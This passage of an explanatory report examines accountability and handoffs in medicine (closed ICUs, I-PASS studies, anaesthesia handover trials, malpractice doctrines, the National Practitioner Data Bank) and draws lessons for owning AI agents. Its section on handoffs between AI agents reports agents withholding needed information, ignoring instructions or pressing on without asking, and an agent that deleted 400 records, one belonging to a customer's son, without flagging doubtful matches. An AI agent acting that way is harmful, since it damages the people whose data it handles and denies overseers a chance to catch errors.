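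The adjusted result depends heavily on the severity scores. If the new team recorded patients' problems more thoroughly, the patients would look sicker on paper and the adjustment would exaggerate the benefit. The main mortality figure also leaves out deaths after patients left the unit. A comparison with the English scheme shows that the hospital changed more than who had the right to decide.

| | England's named GPs | The Seoul unit after it closed |
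|---|---|---|
| Responsible doctor | A GP in the practice, often one already on file | An intensivist replaced the original attending |
| Control of treatment | No new powers described | Passed to the intensivist |
| Control of access | Patients could see any GP in the practice | The intensivist decided on admission and discharge |
| Time | No guaranteed appointments | A dedicated intensivist was present on weekdays during the day |
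| Expertise | The same GPs as before | The same two intensivists as before |

An intensivist who spends the day in the unit will notice more than one who visits to give advice, regardless of who has the final say. Control over admissions could also matter, because the intensivist could turn away patients who were unlikely to benefit. The researchers suggest that this selection might explain why the later patients were sicker. Practice may also have improved for other reasons between 2016 and 2018, and there was no second unit for comparison.

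Other hospitals that changed their staffing had mixed results. *Cardiogenic Shock and the Role of Critical Care Cardiology* describes two cardiac units that went from open to closed. In one, with about 4,000 patients, the adjusted odds of dying in hospital fell by 31%. In the other, with nearly 670, patients left intensive care sooner and staff reported better communication, but mortality did not change significantly. *Clinical impact of physician staffing transition in intensive care units* found no significant change in mortality when a unit switched from high-intensity to low-intensity staffing or back. One reason it offers is that a well-trained doctor still worked there during the low-intensity period, which suggests that expertise mattered more than authority.

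Remote intensive care provides some evidence on the other side. Specialists at a distant centre monitor patients electronically, and some hospitals let them give orders while others let them only advise. *Decision-Making Authority During Tele-ICU Care Reduces Mortality and Length of Stay* (Kalvelage, Rademacher and colleagues, 2021) reviewed studies comparing the two arrangements and concluded in favour of giving the specialists authority. The causal claim in the title is probably too strong, because hospitals that let outside doctors give orders may differ in other ways from those that don't.

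Authority may therefore explain part of the difference between the English scheme and closed units, but nobody has measured how much. The Seoul result makes it plausible that giving specialists control adds something beyond their advice, though Levy's result is a reason not to assume that it always does. The evidence is stronger that naming a doctor is not enough by itself, at least where doctors' working arrangements don't change. A company that records a sponsor for each AI agent and changes nothing else has done roughly what English practices did in 2014, and has little reason to expect better results.

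Even where authority saves no lives, it also affects who can fairly be blamed. If the 80-year-old woman's breathlessness turned out to be heart failure that three different GPs had missed, Dr Khan would be the accountable doctor but could truthfully say that the practice had booked her with other people. An intensivist who controls admission, treatment and discharge has much less of an excuse. But giving the intensivist that control usually means that the patient changes doctors on entering the closed unit and again on leaving. *The Start of a Good Innings, 50 Years of Intensive Care Medicine* lists among the advantages of open units that the doctor who knows the patient best stays in charge from admission to discharge, with less risk of losing information.

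## Handoffs between clinicians

Most changes of doctor in a hospital happen because a shift ends. *Implementing a program to improve handoffs and reduce adverse events* (Jorro-Barón, Suarez-Anzorena and colleagues, 2020) cites an estimate that a typical teaching hospital may have more than 4,000 handoffs a day. At the evening shift change, the attending of record usually stays the same, but the resident who knows the patient goes home, and another resident has to work from whatever the first one passed on.

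A handoff can transfer only information about a patient, or only responsibility for their care. A night doctor may be fully briefed on a patient but assume that the day doctor has dealt with an outstanding blood test. Or the night doctor may accept responsibility for a patient without being told anything useful about them.

### I-PASS, element by element

I-PASS is a training programme built around a five-part script for handoffs. According to Harvard Medical School, the paediatricians Amy Starmer and Christopher Landrigan created it after noticing that residents learned standard formats for taking a patient's history and presenting cases on ward rounds, but had little structure for shift changes. In the table's invented example, a day resident hands off a six-year-old girl with asthma to a night resident at 7 p.m.

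| Element | Example | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Illness severity | "She's one to watch." | Tells the night resident which patients to worry about |
| Patient summary | "She came in this morning with an asthma attack. She's off oxygen and needs her inhaler every three hours." | Passes on the history and current treatment |
| Action list | "Check her potassium at nine and examine her at ten." | Passes on tasks, each with a time |
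| Situation awareness and contingency plans | "If she needs the inhaler more than every two hours, call intensive care." | Passes on what might go wrong and what to do about it |
| Synthesis by the receiver | "So she's improving, but you're still worried. I'll check the potassium at nine, examine her at ten, and call intensive care if she needs the inhaler more than every two hours." | Shows what the night resident understood and agreed to do |

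In the first four elements, the day resident passes information to the night resident, and the action list also assigns work. But only the synthesis shows that any of this reached the night resident. If the night resident had said "potassium at ten", the day resident could have corrected it immediately.

The night resident also accepts the tasks by saying "I'll check". This is the closest I-PASS comes to confirming a transfer of responsibility, and it confirms responsibility for the listed tasks more clearly than for the patient. The script doesn't include a statement by the receiver that the girl is now their patient, or specify when she becomes their patient. I-PASS therefore requires less than the British rule on changing responsible consultants, but more than Entra's automatic transfer of sponsors.

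Before hospitals introduced I-PASS, doctors receiving a handoff often didn't confirm what they had heard. In the six Argentine intensive care units that Jorro-Barón and colleagues studied, receivers summarised the information in only 1.3% of spoken handoffs.

### The nine-hospital study

The main evidence that I-PASS makes patients safer comes from *Changes in medical errors after implementation of a handoff program* (2014), which covered 10,740 admissions at nine paediatric training programmes in the United States and Canada. At each hospital, the researchers counted errors for six months, spent six months introducing I-PASS, then counted again over the same months a year later.

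Medical errors fell by 23%, from 24.5 to 18.8 per 100 admissions. Preventable adverse events (injuries caused by an error) fell by 30%, from 4.7 to 3.3 per 100 admissions. Residents' spoken handoffs took almost no extra time, averaging 2.4 minutes per patient before the programme and 2.5 minutes after.

A research nurse at each hospital searched the records and orders for errors five days a week, and also collected incident reports, accounts from ward nurses and daily surveys of residents. Two doctors then classified each incident without knowing whether it came from before or after the change. They initially agreed on about 70% of incidents and settled the rest by discussion. However, the research nurses knew which period they were in, so a nurse who expected an improvement might have picked out fewer incidents after the change.

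The study had no comparison group of hospitals without I-PASS, so anything else that made the wards safer during the study would look like an effect of I-PASS. But the hospitals started I-PASS in three waves, which makes it less likely that a single outside event explains the results. The rate of unpreventable injuries also hardly changed (3.0 per 100 admissions before I-PASS and 2.8 after). If patients had been healthier in the second period, or if the nurses had searched less carefully for injuries, that rate would probably have fallen too.

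Some types of error fell more than others. Diagnostic errors fell by more than a third, possibly because night residents knew more about what the day team suspected. Medication errors, by far the largest group, went from 12.0 to 11.1 per 100 admissions, a change that could be due to chance. Errors in taking a history or examining a patient fell from 43 to none. That is a surprisingly large effect for a programme about shift changes, and the reviewers may have classified some incidents differently in the second period.

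Errors clearly fell at six of the nine hospitals, rose slightly at two, and fell at one by an amount that could be due to chance. The two hospitals with the highest initial error rates, both above 50 per 100 admissions, accounted for much of the overall reduction. At the other seven, the rate fell from 17.3 to 15.1 per 100 admissions, or about 13%. A hospital with few errors would therefore probably see a smaller reduction than the headline figure.

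Receivers got better at reading back the information at all nine hospitals, including the three where errors did not clearly fall. The study also cannot show that the read-back, or any other single element, reduced errors at the other six. Residents also attended a two-hour workshop and an hour of role-play, completed a computer module and used redesigned written forms. Senior doctors learned to observe handoffs and give feedback, and the hospitals put up posters. Being observed by a senior doctor may have helped the residents as much as the script did.

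### Thirty-two hospitals and the residents' own reports

The 2014 study took place in children's wards with a research team on hand. *Implementation of the I-PASS handoff program in diverse clinical environments* (Starmer, Spector and colleagues, 2023) describes the programme's use in 32 hospitals between 2015 and 2017. About half of the hospitals used it in adult internal medicine, and 12 were community hospitals. Outside mentors held monthly calls with each hospital and visited once, but the hospitals mostly had to pay for their own staff's time.

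The share of spoken handoffs that usually or always included all five elements rose from 20% to 66%, and the share of written ones rose from 10% to 74%. Residents also reported 47% fewer harmful events caused by handoffs. Major events fell from 1.7 to 0.9 per resident per year of work, and minor ones from 17.5 to 9.3.

This 47% is a weaker finding than the 23% and 30% from the earlier study. It comes from a survey that asked residents how many patients had come to harm because of a problematic handoff during their latest stretch of work, typically two to four weeks. Nobody searched the patients' records. To report an event, a resident had to hear about the harm, remember it and blame the handoff. After a workshop and months of posters about better handoffs, some residents may have become less inclined to blame handoffs for harm. Others may have become more alert to handoff problems, which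 would have hidden part of the improvement. Residents returned only 58.6% of the surveys, and, like the earlier study, this one had no comparison group.

Several researchers, including Starmer and Landrigan, own shares in a company that helps hospitals adopt I-PASS. They designed the study before the company existed, and statisticians with no stake in it analysed the data. This reduces some of the concern about the analysis, but the study still lacked an independent count of injuries.

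### Better handoffs without less harm

The Argentine study is a more demanding test because the researchers introduced I-PASS to its six children's intensive care units in a random order between 2018 and 2019. All six units began without it. In principle, this design lets the researchers separate the programme's effect from a general trend over time. Reviewers searched 1,465 patient records for signs of injury.

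The programme raised the share of spoken handoffs in which the receiving doctor summarised what they had heard from 1.3% to 87.6%. But the rate of preventable adverse events was 60.4 per 1,000 days in hospital both with and without I-PASS (rate ratio 1.0, 95% confidence interval 0.74 to 1.34). Staff didn't report an improvement either. In the first survey, 41.5% said that important information was often lost during shift changes, compared with 44.8% in the second.

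The confidence interval includes a reduction of up to 26%, so a useful benefit is still possible. Jorro-Barón and colleagues designed the trial to detect a much larger reduction in preventable events, from 12% to 4.5%. In addition, about a third of the preventable injuries were hospital-acquired infections, which better handoffs may do little to prevent. The 2014 study found no change in infections either.

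Stenquist, Yeung and colleagues (2022) found similar results among orthopaedic surgeons in Boston. *Sustained Improvement in Quality of Patient Handoffs After Orthopaedic Surgery I-PASS Intervention* reports that eight of nine targeted parts of the written handoff were still better after 18 months, but rates of readmission and urinary infection did not change significantly. These outcomes have many causes, few of which depend on handoffs between residents.

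Training therefore reliably produces more complete handoffs. It probably also prevents injuries on general children's wards, where the 2014 researchers searched the records, but this is much less certain elsewhere. A hospital that checks only whether its doctors follow the script will not learn whether the training prevents injuries.

### Keeping the same doctor

Even after a perfect handoff, the night resident has not spent the day with the patient, so having fewer handoffs may be safer than improving them.

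In *Does housestaff discontinuity of care increase the risk for preventable adverse events?*, Petersen, Brennan and colleagues (1994) studied this question at an urban teaching hospital. They followed all 3,146 patients admitted to the medical service over four months and asked doctors to report complications confidentially. A panel of three specialists confirmed 124 adverse events and judged 54 of them potentially preventable. The researchers then compared each patient who had a potentially preventable event with two similar patients who had not.

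Cross-coverage is care by a resident from outside the patient's usual team. In one case-control study, 26% of patients who had a preventable event were under cross-coverage at the time, compared with 12% of controls. After adjustment for how ill the patients were, the odds of a preventable event were 6.1 times as high under cross-coverage (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 26.7).

That estimate is large but very imprecise, because 26% of 54 is only about 14 patients. It may also reflect when cross-coverage happens. A doctor on night duty typically has more patients, most of them unfamiliar, and less supervision from seniors. Even a resident who knew every patient might make more mistakes with a heavier workload and less supervision.

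Later studies did not find the same danger. *Inpatient housestaff discontinuity of care and patient adverse events* (Fletcher, Singh and Schapira, 2016) followed patients at three sites and found no relationship between changes of resident and adverse events. *The effect of hospitalist discontinuity on adverse events* (O'Leary, Turner and Christensen, 2015) found that transfers between hospitalists, the senior doctors who specialise in caring for inpatients, did not appear to be associated with harm. Hospitals may have become better at handoffs since 1994, or the original estimate may have been too high.

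Limits on residents' working hours reduce fatigue but mean more shift changes, which affect continuity of care. Two large American trials tested these limits. The FIRST trial, reported in *National Cluster-Randomized Trial of Duty-Hour Flexibility in Surgical Training* (2016), randomly assigned 117 general surgery programmes to keep the standard limits or to let residents work longer when a patient needed them. Death or serious complications were about equally common, at 9.1% with flexible hours and 9.0% with standard hours. Henry writes in *Findings on flexible duty hours for medical residents* that the flexible hours improved continuity of care but had some negative effects on residents' personal lives.

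The iCOMPARE trial did much the same in internal medicine in 2015–16. Programmes with flexible hours could have first-year residents work for up to 24 hours, plus four more, instead of 16. This did not raise the share of patients who died within 30 days by more than the trial's margin, but the researchers could not rule out that flexible hours somewhat increased readmissions within 30 days or long hospital stays.

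Both trials tested whether longer hours were acceptably safe, not whether continuity saves lives. Programmes could choose how much of the flexibility to use. Residents who stayed on with their patients were also more tired, so harm from fatigue could have cancelled out a benefit from fewer handoffs. Still, if each avoided handoff prevented much harm, the flexible programmes should have done noticeably better, and they did not.

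### Anaesthetists who change during an operation

Operating theatres allow a more direct comparison, because an anaesthetist either stays until the end of the operation or hands over to a colleague. A very large observational study and a randomised trial of these handovers reached opposite conclusions.

In a study published in 2018, researchers in Ontario examined the records of 313,066 adults who had major surgery between 2009 and 2015. They identified 5,941 operations with a complete handoff between anaesthetists, using a billing code that only the replacement could claim. Of the patients who had these operations, 44% died, returned to hospital or had a major complication within 30 days, compared with 29% of the others. Adjusting for age, illness, length of surgery and other factors roughly halved the gap.

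Meersch, Weiss and colleagues (2022) ran the HandiCAP trial at 12 centres in Germany, reported in *Effect of intraoperative handovers of anesthesia care on mortality*. They randomly assigned 1,817 patients with serious existing illness either to have a handoff between anaesthetists during their operation or to keep the same one.

| | Ontario study | HandiCAP trial |
|---|---|---|
| What determined whether there was a handoff | Work schedules and how the operation went | Random assignment |
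| Death, readmission or serious complication with a handoff | 35.9%, after adjustment | 30% |
| Same outcome without a handoff | 29.1%, after adjustment | 33% |
| Difference, with 95% confidence interval | 6.8 points worse (4.5 to 9.1 worse) | 2.5 points better (6.8 better to 1.9 worse) |

The two confidence intervals do not overlap, so chance is unlikely to explain the disagreement. A better explanation is that trouble during surgery leads to handoffs. The median Ontario operation with a handoff lasted 275 minutes, compared with 180 for those without, and a larger share of the operations with handoffs were urgent. The researchers adjusted for duration and urgency, but two six-hour operations can be long for different reasons. A hospital can arrange the rota around an operation planned for six hours. An operation planned for three hours that takes six because the patient bled is more likely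 to run past the end of the anaesthetist's shift, and that patient is already in danger before the handoff.

One of the Ontario results supports the same conclusion. After adjustment, surgical wounds reopened in 6.4% of patients with a handoff and 3.5% of those without. That complication seems to depend more on the patient and the surgery than on what one anaesthetist told another.

More observational studies might not settle the matter. *Does intraoperative anesthesia handovers associated with adverse outcomes?* (Zou, Chen and Zhang, 2026) combined 14 studies with over a million patients and found a 44% higher risk of death or complications in hospital after a handoff. But 13 of the 14 looked back at existing records, and long, difficult operations could bias all of them in the same way. HandiCAP was the only trial. The studies' results also varied far more than chance would explain. *Lack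 of association between intraoperative handoff of care and postoperative complications*, one of the 14, raises a similar concern about the length of surgery, which earlier work had linked to both handoffs and bad outcomes. It found no association between handoffs and harm in one American hospital's records of 140,754 operations. Patients whose anaesthetist took a break and then returned had slightly fewer complications.

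HandiCAP is the better evidence on whether the handoff itself does harm, but it covers a limited range of handoffs. In a talk summarised by Rethinking Clinical Trials, the lead investigator noted that the trial left out operations at night and on weekends, when staff are more tired. German hospitals also have a supervising anaesthetist responsible for three or four operating rooms, so in many of the trial's handoffs a senior doctor may have known the patient throughout. In Ontario, one physician typically looked after the patient directly and then left. If that difference matters, it supports keeping someone in overall charge while the person doing the work changes, although the trial did not test this.

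None of the German hospitals used a standard script. The investigators told the anaesthetists what information to pass on but let them decide how, so HandiCAP doesn't show whether a script like I-PASS would have made the handoffs safer.

### Handoff failures in malpractice claims

Much of the concern about handoffs comes from cases that ended badly. *Frequency and Nature of Communication and Handoff Failures in Medical Malpractice Claims* (Humphrey et al., 2022) reviewed a sample of American malpractice claims and found a communication failure in about half. Around 40% of those failures involved a handoff, which would be roughly one claim in five.

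The one-in-five figure applies only to claims, so it doesn't show how often handoffs go wrong or what share of all injuries they cause. To calculate an error rate, researchers need to know how many handoffs took place, and claims cover only patients who were harmed and complained. A hospital with 4,000 handoffs a day has almost 1.5 million a year. Ten claims from that year could come from ten faulty handoffs, or from ten thousand if nurses caught most of the errors or patients survived them without noticing.

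A reviewer who knows that the patient died may also see a missing sentence in the handoff as more significant than it seemed at the time. Reviewers cannot tell how often the same sentence was missing when patients did well unless they look at those handoffs too. A collection of claims lacks this comparison group, which Petersen and colleagues had.

The figures that often introduce research on handoffs have the same weakness. *Secondary analysis of hand-offs in internal medicine using the I-PASS mnemonic* attributes 80% of serious medical errors to ineffective handoffs, while Starmer and colleagues attribute about two-thirds of the most serious hospital events partly to communication errors of all kinds. Both percentages describe how investigators explained serious failures that were already known. They are useful for finding out what goes wrong in a handoff, such as nobody mentioning a test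 result, but not for estimating how often this happens.

### Handoffs between AI agents

AI agents lose information in some of the same ways. Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025) describes a lead agent that splits a question among several others. In early versions, the lead agent gave instructions as short as a request to research the semiconductor shortage. One agent then looked into the 2021 car chip crisis, while two others duplicated each other's work on 2025 supply chains. Anthropic then had the lead agent give each of the others an objective, a format for the answer, guidance on sources and clear limits to the task. These instructions are close to a patient summary and an action list. Anthropic also had agents save their results in files that others could open, because each retelling lost some detail.

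Receiving agents can fail as well. *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025) identifies 14 types of failure in records of agents working together. In some cases, an agent withheld information that another needed. In others, the receiving agent ignored what it had been told, or carried on with unclear instructions instead of asking for clarification. In one example, an agent had the required username format but did not pass it on. The agent in charge repeatedly tried the wrong login details without asking, and the task failed.

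Both accounts concern systems from 2025, and newer models may make fewer of these mistakes. Neither account measures how often the mistakes harm anyone. They also don't test whether a read-back between agents would prevent errors, as the hospital studies tried to do for doctors.

Software can pass on the full record much more easily than a tired resident, who has a few minutes per patient. But a complete record can still hide the one fact that matters. A read-back is most useful to the named owner, who still answers for the result. At the insurance broker, the agent that found the duplicates could have marked the pairs with different dates of birth as doubtful. If the deleting agent had then had to tell the manager that it was about to remove 400 records, nine of them doubtful, the manager could have looked at those nine names before the son's was deleted.

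## Malpractice law and who pays for a team's error

When a clinical team injures a patient, a court may have to decide who pays. In the mid-twentieth century, American courts often made the surgeon pay for mistakes by anyone in the operating room, even if the surgeon had done nothing wrong. Many courts have since made the hospital pay instead, because it hires the staff and decides how they work.

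### The captain of the ship

In December 1943, an obstetrician in Philadelphia delivered a baby girl by caesarean section. He had agreed to operate and to care for the baby until the family doctor took over, for a fee of $200. He had asked for a particular intern, a junior doctor on the hospital's staff, to help with the baby. The mother bled heavily and needed all the obstetrician's attention, while the intern treated the girl's eyes with silver nitrate, a caustic solution that prevents infection. The correct treatment was one or two drops in each eye, promptly rinsed out. A nurse testified that the intern squirted the solution from a syringe, twice into the right eye, and had not rinsed it when she left the room some minutes later. The girl lost that eye, and the solution permanently scarred the other.

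The girl's father sued the obstetrician on her behalf and his own, although he did not accuse the doctor of any mistake. The trial judge ended the case before it reached the jury, but the Supreme Court of Pennsylvania revived it in *McConnell v. Williams* (1949). The court relied on vicarious liability, which ordinarily makes an employer pay for harm that an employee negligently causes at work. It reasoned that a hospital can lend an employee to a surgeon, who then becomes the employer for that task. Under the control test, courts treat the surgeon as the employer if the surgeon had the right to direct both what the employee did and how they did it.

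The obstetrician had testified that everyone in the operating room had to follow his orders. The court compared him to the captain of a ship and quoted an earlier judgment that "responsibility is commensurate with authority." It held that a jury could find him liable for the intern's negligence.

The obstetrician's right to give orders was enough, whether or not he used it. He had the authority to correct the intern but no chance to watch the intern's work, because the patient in front of him was bleeding. A later Pennsylvania case, *Rockwell v. Kaplan*, applied the same reasoning to an anaesthetist. The surgeon agreed that the anaesthetist would have to stop if told to, and the court took this as a sign that the anaesthetist was working for the surgeon.

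One judge in *McConnell* dissented because the obstetrician had not hired the intern, did not pay him and could not dismiss him. The dissent also mentioned charitable immunity, a rule under which a non-profit hospital did not have to pay for its employees' negligence. This may explain why the father sued the obstetrician and not the hospital. The majority worried that if surgeons didn't pay either, patients injured during operations would often have nobody to claim against. The court therefore used the captain-of-the-ship doctrine to decide who should pay, and did not argue that it would make operations safer.

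### Why courts abandoned the doctrine

The Pennsylvania court narrowed the doctrine in 1971. According to a lower court's account in *Tonsic v. Wagner*, the surgeon in that case had left before an intern and a resident closed the incision with a sponge still inside. The higher court held that the surgeon was not necessarily responsible for the intern and resident.

*Norvin Lewis v. Physicians Insurance Company of Wisconsin* (2001), another case about a lost sponge, contains one of the fullest rejections of the doctrine. In November 1993, a surgeon removed Norvin Lewis's gallbladder at a county hospital. Two hospital nurses counted the sponges four times and believed they had them all. The following January, the surgeon operated again and found the missing one. Lewis agreed that the surgeon had not been negligent but argued that the surgeon should still pay for the nurses' mistake. The trial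 judge accepted this, saying that the doctor "is responsible for everything".

The Supreme Court of Wisconsin disagreed. It called vicarious liability a severe exception to the principle that people answer only for their own acts, and saw no good reason to extend it here. The hospital had chosen the nurses, and its procedures made them responsible for the count. State rules also required one of the nurses to make sure the count happened. Wisconsin had abolished charitable immunity in 1961, so patients no longer needed to sue the surgeon in place of the hospital. The court added that operating rooms had become more specialised, so the surgeon had less control over everyone else.

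By then, courts in Iowa, New Jersey, Ohio, Oregon, Tennessee, Texas and West Virginia had also refused to use the doctrine or criticised it. North Dakota kept it only for nurses under a doctor's direct control.

The decision left Lewis to bear $100,000 of his $150,000 in losses, because the law capped the county hospital's liability at $50,000. The Supreme Court of Wisconsin acknowledged that this was harsh, but it thought that making surgeons cover the gap would drive them away from government hospitals. It left any change to the legislature.

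In a separate opinion, Wisconsin's chief justice wrote that surgeons can still be liable for nurses under their supervision and control, and that a jury should normally decide whether a surgeon had that control. She also warned that a hospital procedure assigning the sponge count to nurses might not excuse a surgeon who should have supervised it. LSU Law's *Hospital Employees*, a guide to medical law, explains that courts may hold a surgeon liable for a nurse whose help with the operation the surgeon is directing, but usually not for the sponge count, because the hospital controls it.

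An AI agent is not an employee, so these rules do not apply to it directly. But the control test is useful for checking what powers a single-owner scheme gives the person it names. The test covers both the power to stop work and the power to change how it is done, and a sponsor in Entra has only the first over an agent.

### The hospital's own negligence

A hospital can be liable for its employees' mistakes, under vicarious liability, and for its own negligence, such as employing too few trained nurses.

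The best-known case on a hospital's own negligence began on 5 November 1960, when 18-year-old Dorrence Darling broke his leg in a college football game in Illinois. The doctor on emergency call put the leg in a plaster cast. Darling was soon in great pain, and his toes swelled, darkened and eventually went cold. The doctor made small cuts in the cast over the next two days and split it open on the third, when the room smelled terrible. After another eleven days, Darling was moved to a larger hospital, where surgeons could not save the leg and amputated it below the knee.

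The doctor settled for $40,000 before the trial. The jury awarded $150,000 against the hospital, which owed the remaining $110,000. On appeal, the hospital argued that only a licensed individual can practise medicine, so it had no power to tell a doctor what to do. The Supreme Court of Illinois rejected that argument in *Darling v. Charleston Community Memorial Hospital* (1965). It held that either of two failures was enough to support the verdict. The hospital had too few nurses able to recognise that the leg was dying, and it had neither reviewed the doctor's treatment nor required him to consult a specialist.

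The court also said that the nurses should have told the doctor about the failing circulation and, if he did nothing, told the hospital's management. This rule gives the patient some protection when the person named as responsible is the one making the mistake. Few of the rules for AI agents contain anything like it.

The hospital had only $100,000 of insurance and asked the court to reduce the judgment to that sum. The court refused and ended charitable immunity in Illinois, reasoning that if a charity owed only what its insurance covered, it could decide how much it would have to pay.

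### Dividing a $1 million verdict

An invented case shows how much these rules matter to each party. A patient's attending surgeon closes a wound with a sponge still inside. The hospital had never trained the nurse to count sponges, the nurse miscounted, and the attending skipped a final check. A jury awards the patient $1 million and assigns 50% of the fault to the hospital, 30% to the nurse and 20% to the attending. The nurse is a hospital employee and has no money. The attending has privileges at the hospital but is not its employee.

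Under several-only liability, each party owes only its own share, whereas under joint and several liability the patient can collect the whole sum from any one of them. The table shows what the hospital and the attending would owe if the nurse could pay nothing.

| Rule | Hospital owes | Attending owes | Patient can collect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Several-only, and nobody answers for the nurse | $500,000 | $200,000 | $700,000 |
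| Several-only, and the hospital answers for the nurse | $800,000 | $200,000 | $1 million |
| Captain of the ship, so the attending answers for the nurse | $500,000 | $500,000 | $1 million |
| Joint and several, and the hospital answers for the nurse | Up to $1 million | Up to $1 million | $1 million in total |

The first row is mainly for comparison, because employers are almost always liable for their employees' negligence at work. The third row is simplified. A court in 1949 would probably not have divided the fault into percentages, and a charitable hospital would have been immune. If the court had also made the surgeon jointly liable for the hospital's half, the surgeon would have owed the full $1 million for skipping one check.

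Joint and several liability makes little difference if everybody can pay. The hospital might pay the patient $1 million and then recover $200,000 from the attending, which gives the same result as the second row. But if the hospital went bankrupt, the attending would owe the full $1 million. Under the several-only rule, the attending would still owe only $200,000, and the patient would lose the other $800,000. States disagree about who should bear the risk that one party can't pay, and many have restricted joint and several liability.

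The jury finds the attending 20% at fault in every row, but the attending could owe $200,000, $500,000 or $1 million, depending on the state, the decade and the hospital's finances. The size of the payment is therefore a poor guide to how badly the doctor behaved.

If the hospital also employed the attending, it would be liable for all three shares, just as the insurance broker would ordinarily be liable for its manager's carelessness.

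### The National Practitioner Data Bank

Doctors usually carry insurance, so the attending's insurer would probably pay the $200,000. But the payment would also go on the attending's record in the National Practitioner Data Bank, which hospitals and licensing boards consult when they check a doctor's history. Congress created the Data Bank in 1986 to stop health workers from escaping a bad record by moving to another state. By the end of 2024, it held more than 1.87 million reports, including malpractice payments and disciplinary actions, according to *Medical Malpractice Payment Reporting (MMPR)*, a presentation by two Data Bank officials (Lockett-Amaechi and Taylor, 2025).

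An insurer or hospital that pays a malpractice claim for a practitioner's benefit must report the payment, however small. This requirement applies only if the patient demanded money in writing and both the claim and the settlement or judgment identify the practitioner. It applies even if nobody found the care substandard, and a report does not mean that malpractice occurred. An insurer that settles a weak claim against a careful doctor to save legal costs must therefore still report the payment. The prospect of a report can lead a doctor to resist a settlement that the patient and the insurer would both accept.

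The Data Bank does not record payments made solely on behalf of a hospital, clinic or group practice. If the patient in the sponge case claimed only against the hospital and the hospital paid the whole $1 million, the Data Bank would have no report on the attending or the nurse. The consumer group Public Citizen calls this the "corporate shield". In *'Corporate Shield' Loophole Violates Federal Law and Jeopardizes Patient Safety* (2014), it describes hospitals' lawyers asking patients, often during settlement talks, to drop a doctor from a claim and leave the hospital as the defendant.

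The Data Bank's current rules are stricter than that description suggests. Under the guidance in its newsletter, *NPDB Insights* (2025), a payment is reportable if the patient drops the doctor from the claim in exchange for the settlement, but not if the patient did so earlier and it wasn't a condition of the settlement. This distinction could be hard to enforce, since an outsider would have to know why the patient dropped the doctor. Patients can also leave the doctor out of the claim from the start. The law firm Frier Levitt says many providers try to settle under the name of their practice to avoid a report.

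The underlying law seems broader than these rules. According to LSU Law's *National Practitioner Data Bank*, the law requires a report to name any practitioner "for whose benefit the payment is made", which could include a doctor not mentioned in the claim. Public Citizen says the agency that runs the Data Bank acknowledged the conflict in 1998 and proposed a stricter rule, but withdrew it in 2009. In September 2016, the agency rejected Public Citizen's request for a change, according to a timeline in *Petition to HHS to Close the Corporate Shield Loophole*.

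The resulting record of individuals can list a doctor who did nothing wrong and leave out one who did. It is also a poor source for studying which doctors are dangerous, because nobody can count how many were left out through settlements. As hospitals and other companies employ more doctors, these employers have more opportunities to settle claims in their own names.

### Does the threat of a lawsuit improve care?

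Supporters of personal liability argue that doctors take more care if they could lose money, time and reputation over a mistake. *Malpractice Liability and Health Care Quality* (Mello, Frakes and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 37 studies published between 1990 and November 2019 that compared doctors or places facing more legal risk with those facing less. Measures of that risk included insurance premiums, past claims, the size of payments, and state laws limiting what patients can recover.

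| Outcome | Studies | No association with legal risk | Some evidence of an association |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obstetric care, such as birth injuries | 16 | 9 | 7 |
| Deaths outside obstetrics | 20 | 15 | 5 |
| Readmissions and avoidable admissions | 7 | 7 | 0 |
| Other measures, such as patient satisfaction | 12 | 7 | 5 |

The rows add up to more than 37 because some studies measured several outcomes. Mello and colleagues concluded that greater liability, at least in its current form, was not associated with better care.

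The studies differed too much for the reviewers to combine them into one estimate, so they described and counted them instead. This approach can hide a small benefit, since a study with too few patients may find nothing even when an effect exists. An accompanying editorial, *Malpractice Liability and Quality of Care* (2020), argued that including studies of subtle legal changes may also have pushed the review towards finding no effect, because doctors often misunderstand the law in their state and do not respond to real differences in their legal risk. A doctor who has never heard of a new limit on damages, for example, will not become less careful because of it.

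The US military provides a comparison between some liability and none, which avoids part of this problem. Active-duty personnel could not sue for malpractice when military doctors treated them on a base. Their family members and retired personnel could sue over treatment in the same hospitals, as could anyone the military sent to a civilian hospital.

*Medical Spending Is Higher When Doctors Can Be Sued* (2018), a summary from the National Bureau of Economic Research, explains how the economists Michael Frakes and Jonathan Gruber used these rules. They had records of nearly 12 million people from 2003 to 2013 and focused on hospital inpatients. They compared active-duty patients treated on and off base, and used the other patients to account for general differences between military and civilian hospitals. They also studied the effects of base hospital closures, which moved many active-duty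 patients to civilian hospitals, where they could sue.

Both methods gave similar results. Patients who could not sue received about 5% less care, measured by spending, and 22% less diagnostic testing. Their death and readmission rates were no higher. Doctors probably ordered some tests to protect themselves, without noticeable benefit to patients.

The published version, *Defensive Medicine* (Frakes and Gruber, 2019), calls the evidence for the 5% figure "suggestive". Active-duty personnel are healthier than most patients and seldom die in hospital, so a modest increase in errors might not have shown up in the death rate. Military doctors are also more likely to be on a salary, and doctors who earn more by ordering more tests might respond differently. The comparison also assumes that moving between military and civilian hospitals affects active-duty patients and other patients in the same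 way. *Public and Private Options in Practice* (Frakes, Gruber and Justicz, 2023) did find a difference between the two kinds of hospital, with notably better outcomes for births off base.

Other research is consistent with the idea that fear of lawsuits changes what doctors do, but it doesn't show that this fear makes their care safer. *Association of physician malpractice claims rates with admissions for low-risk chest pain* found that emergency departments admitted more patients with lower-risk chest pain in states and years with more malpractice claims. *Burnout, PTSD, and Medical Error* cites a survey of 282 doctors who had recently faced a claim, in which 36.2% said they now ordered more tests and 21.6% said they avoided certain patients.

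The same review cites an estimate that up to 99% of doctors in high-risk specialties will have faced at least one claim by age 65. If nearly every surgeon gets sued eventually, having been sued is weak evidence of carelessness. A surgeon may reasonably see lawsuits as a risk of the job and respond by avoiding difficult patients.

Some of the evidence is more favourable to malpractice law. Frakes and Jena (2016), in *Does Medical Malpractice Law Improve Health Care Quality*, found signs that care improved when states raised the clinical standard that defines negligence. Limits on damages for pain and suffering did not seem to make care worse. This suggests that doctors respond more to what the law expects of them than to how much a patient can win. However, care did not seem to get worse when states lowered the standard, possibly because doctors kept practising as they had learned to.

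These studies show that reformers cannot assume that more liability means fewer injuries. But the studies mostly concern changes to a system in which every doctor already has some legal risk, a licence to lose and colleagues who notice mistakes, so they do not show that personal liability has no effect on safety.

### Making the organisation pay

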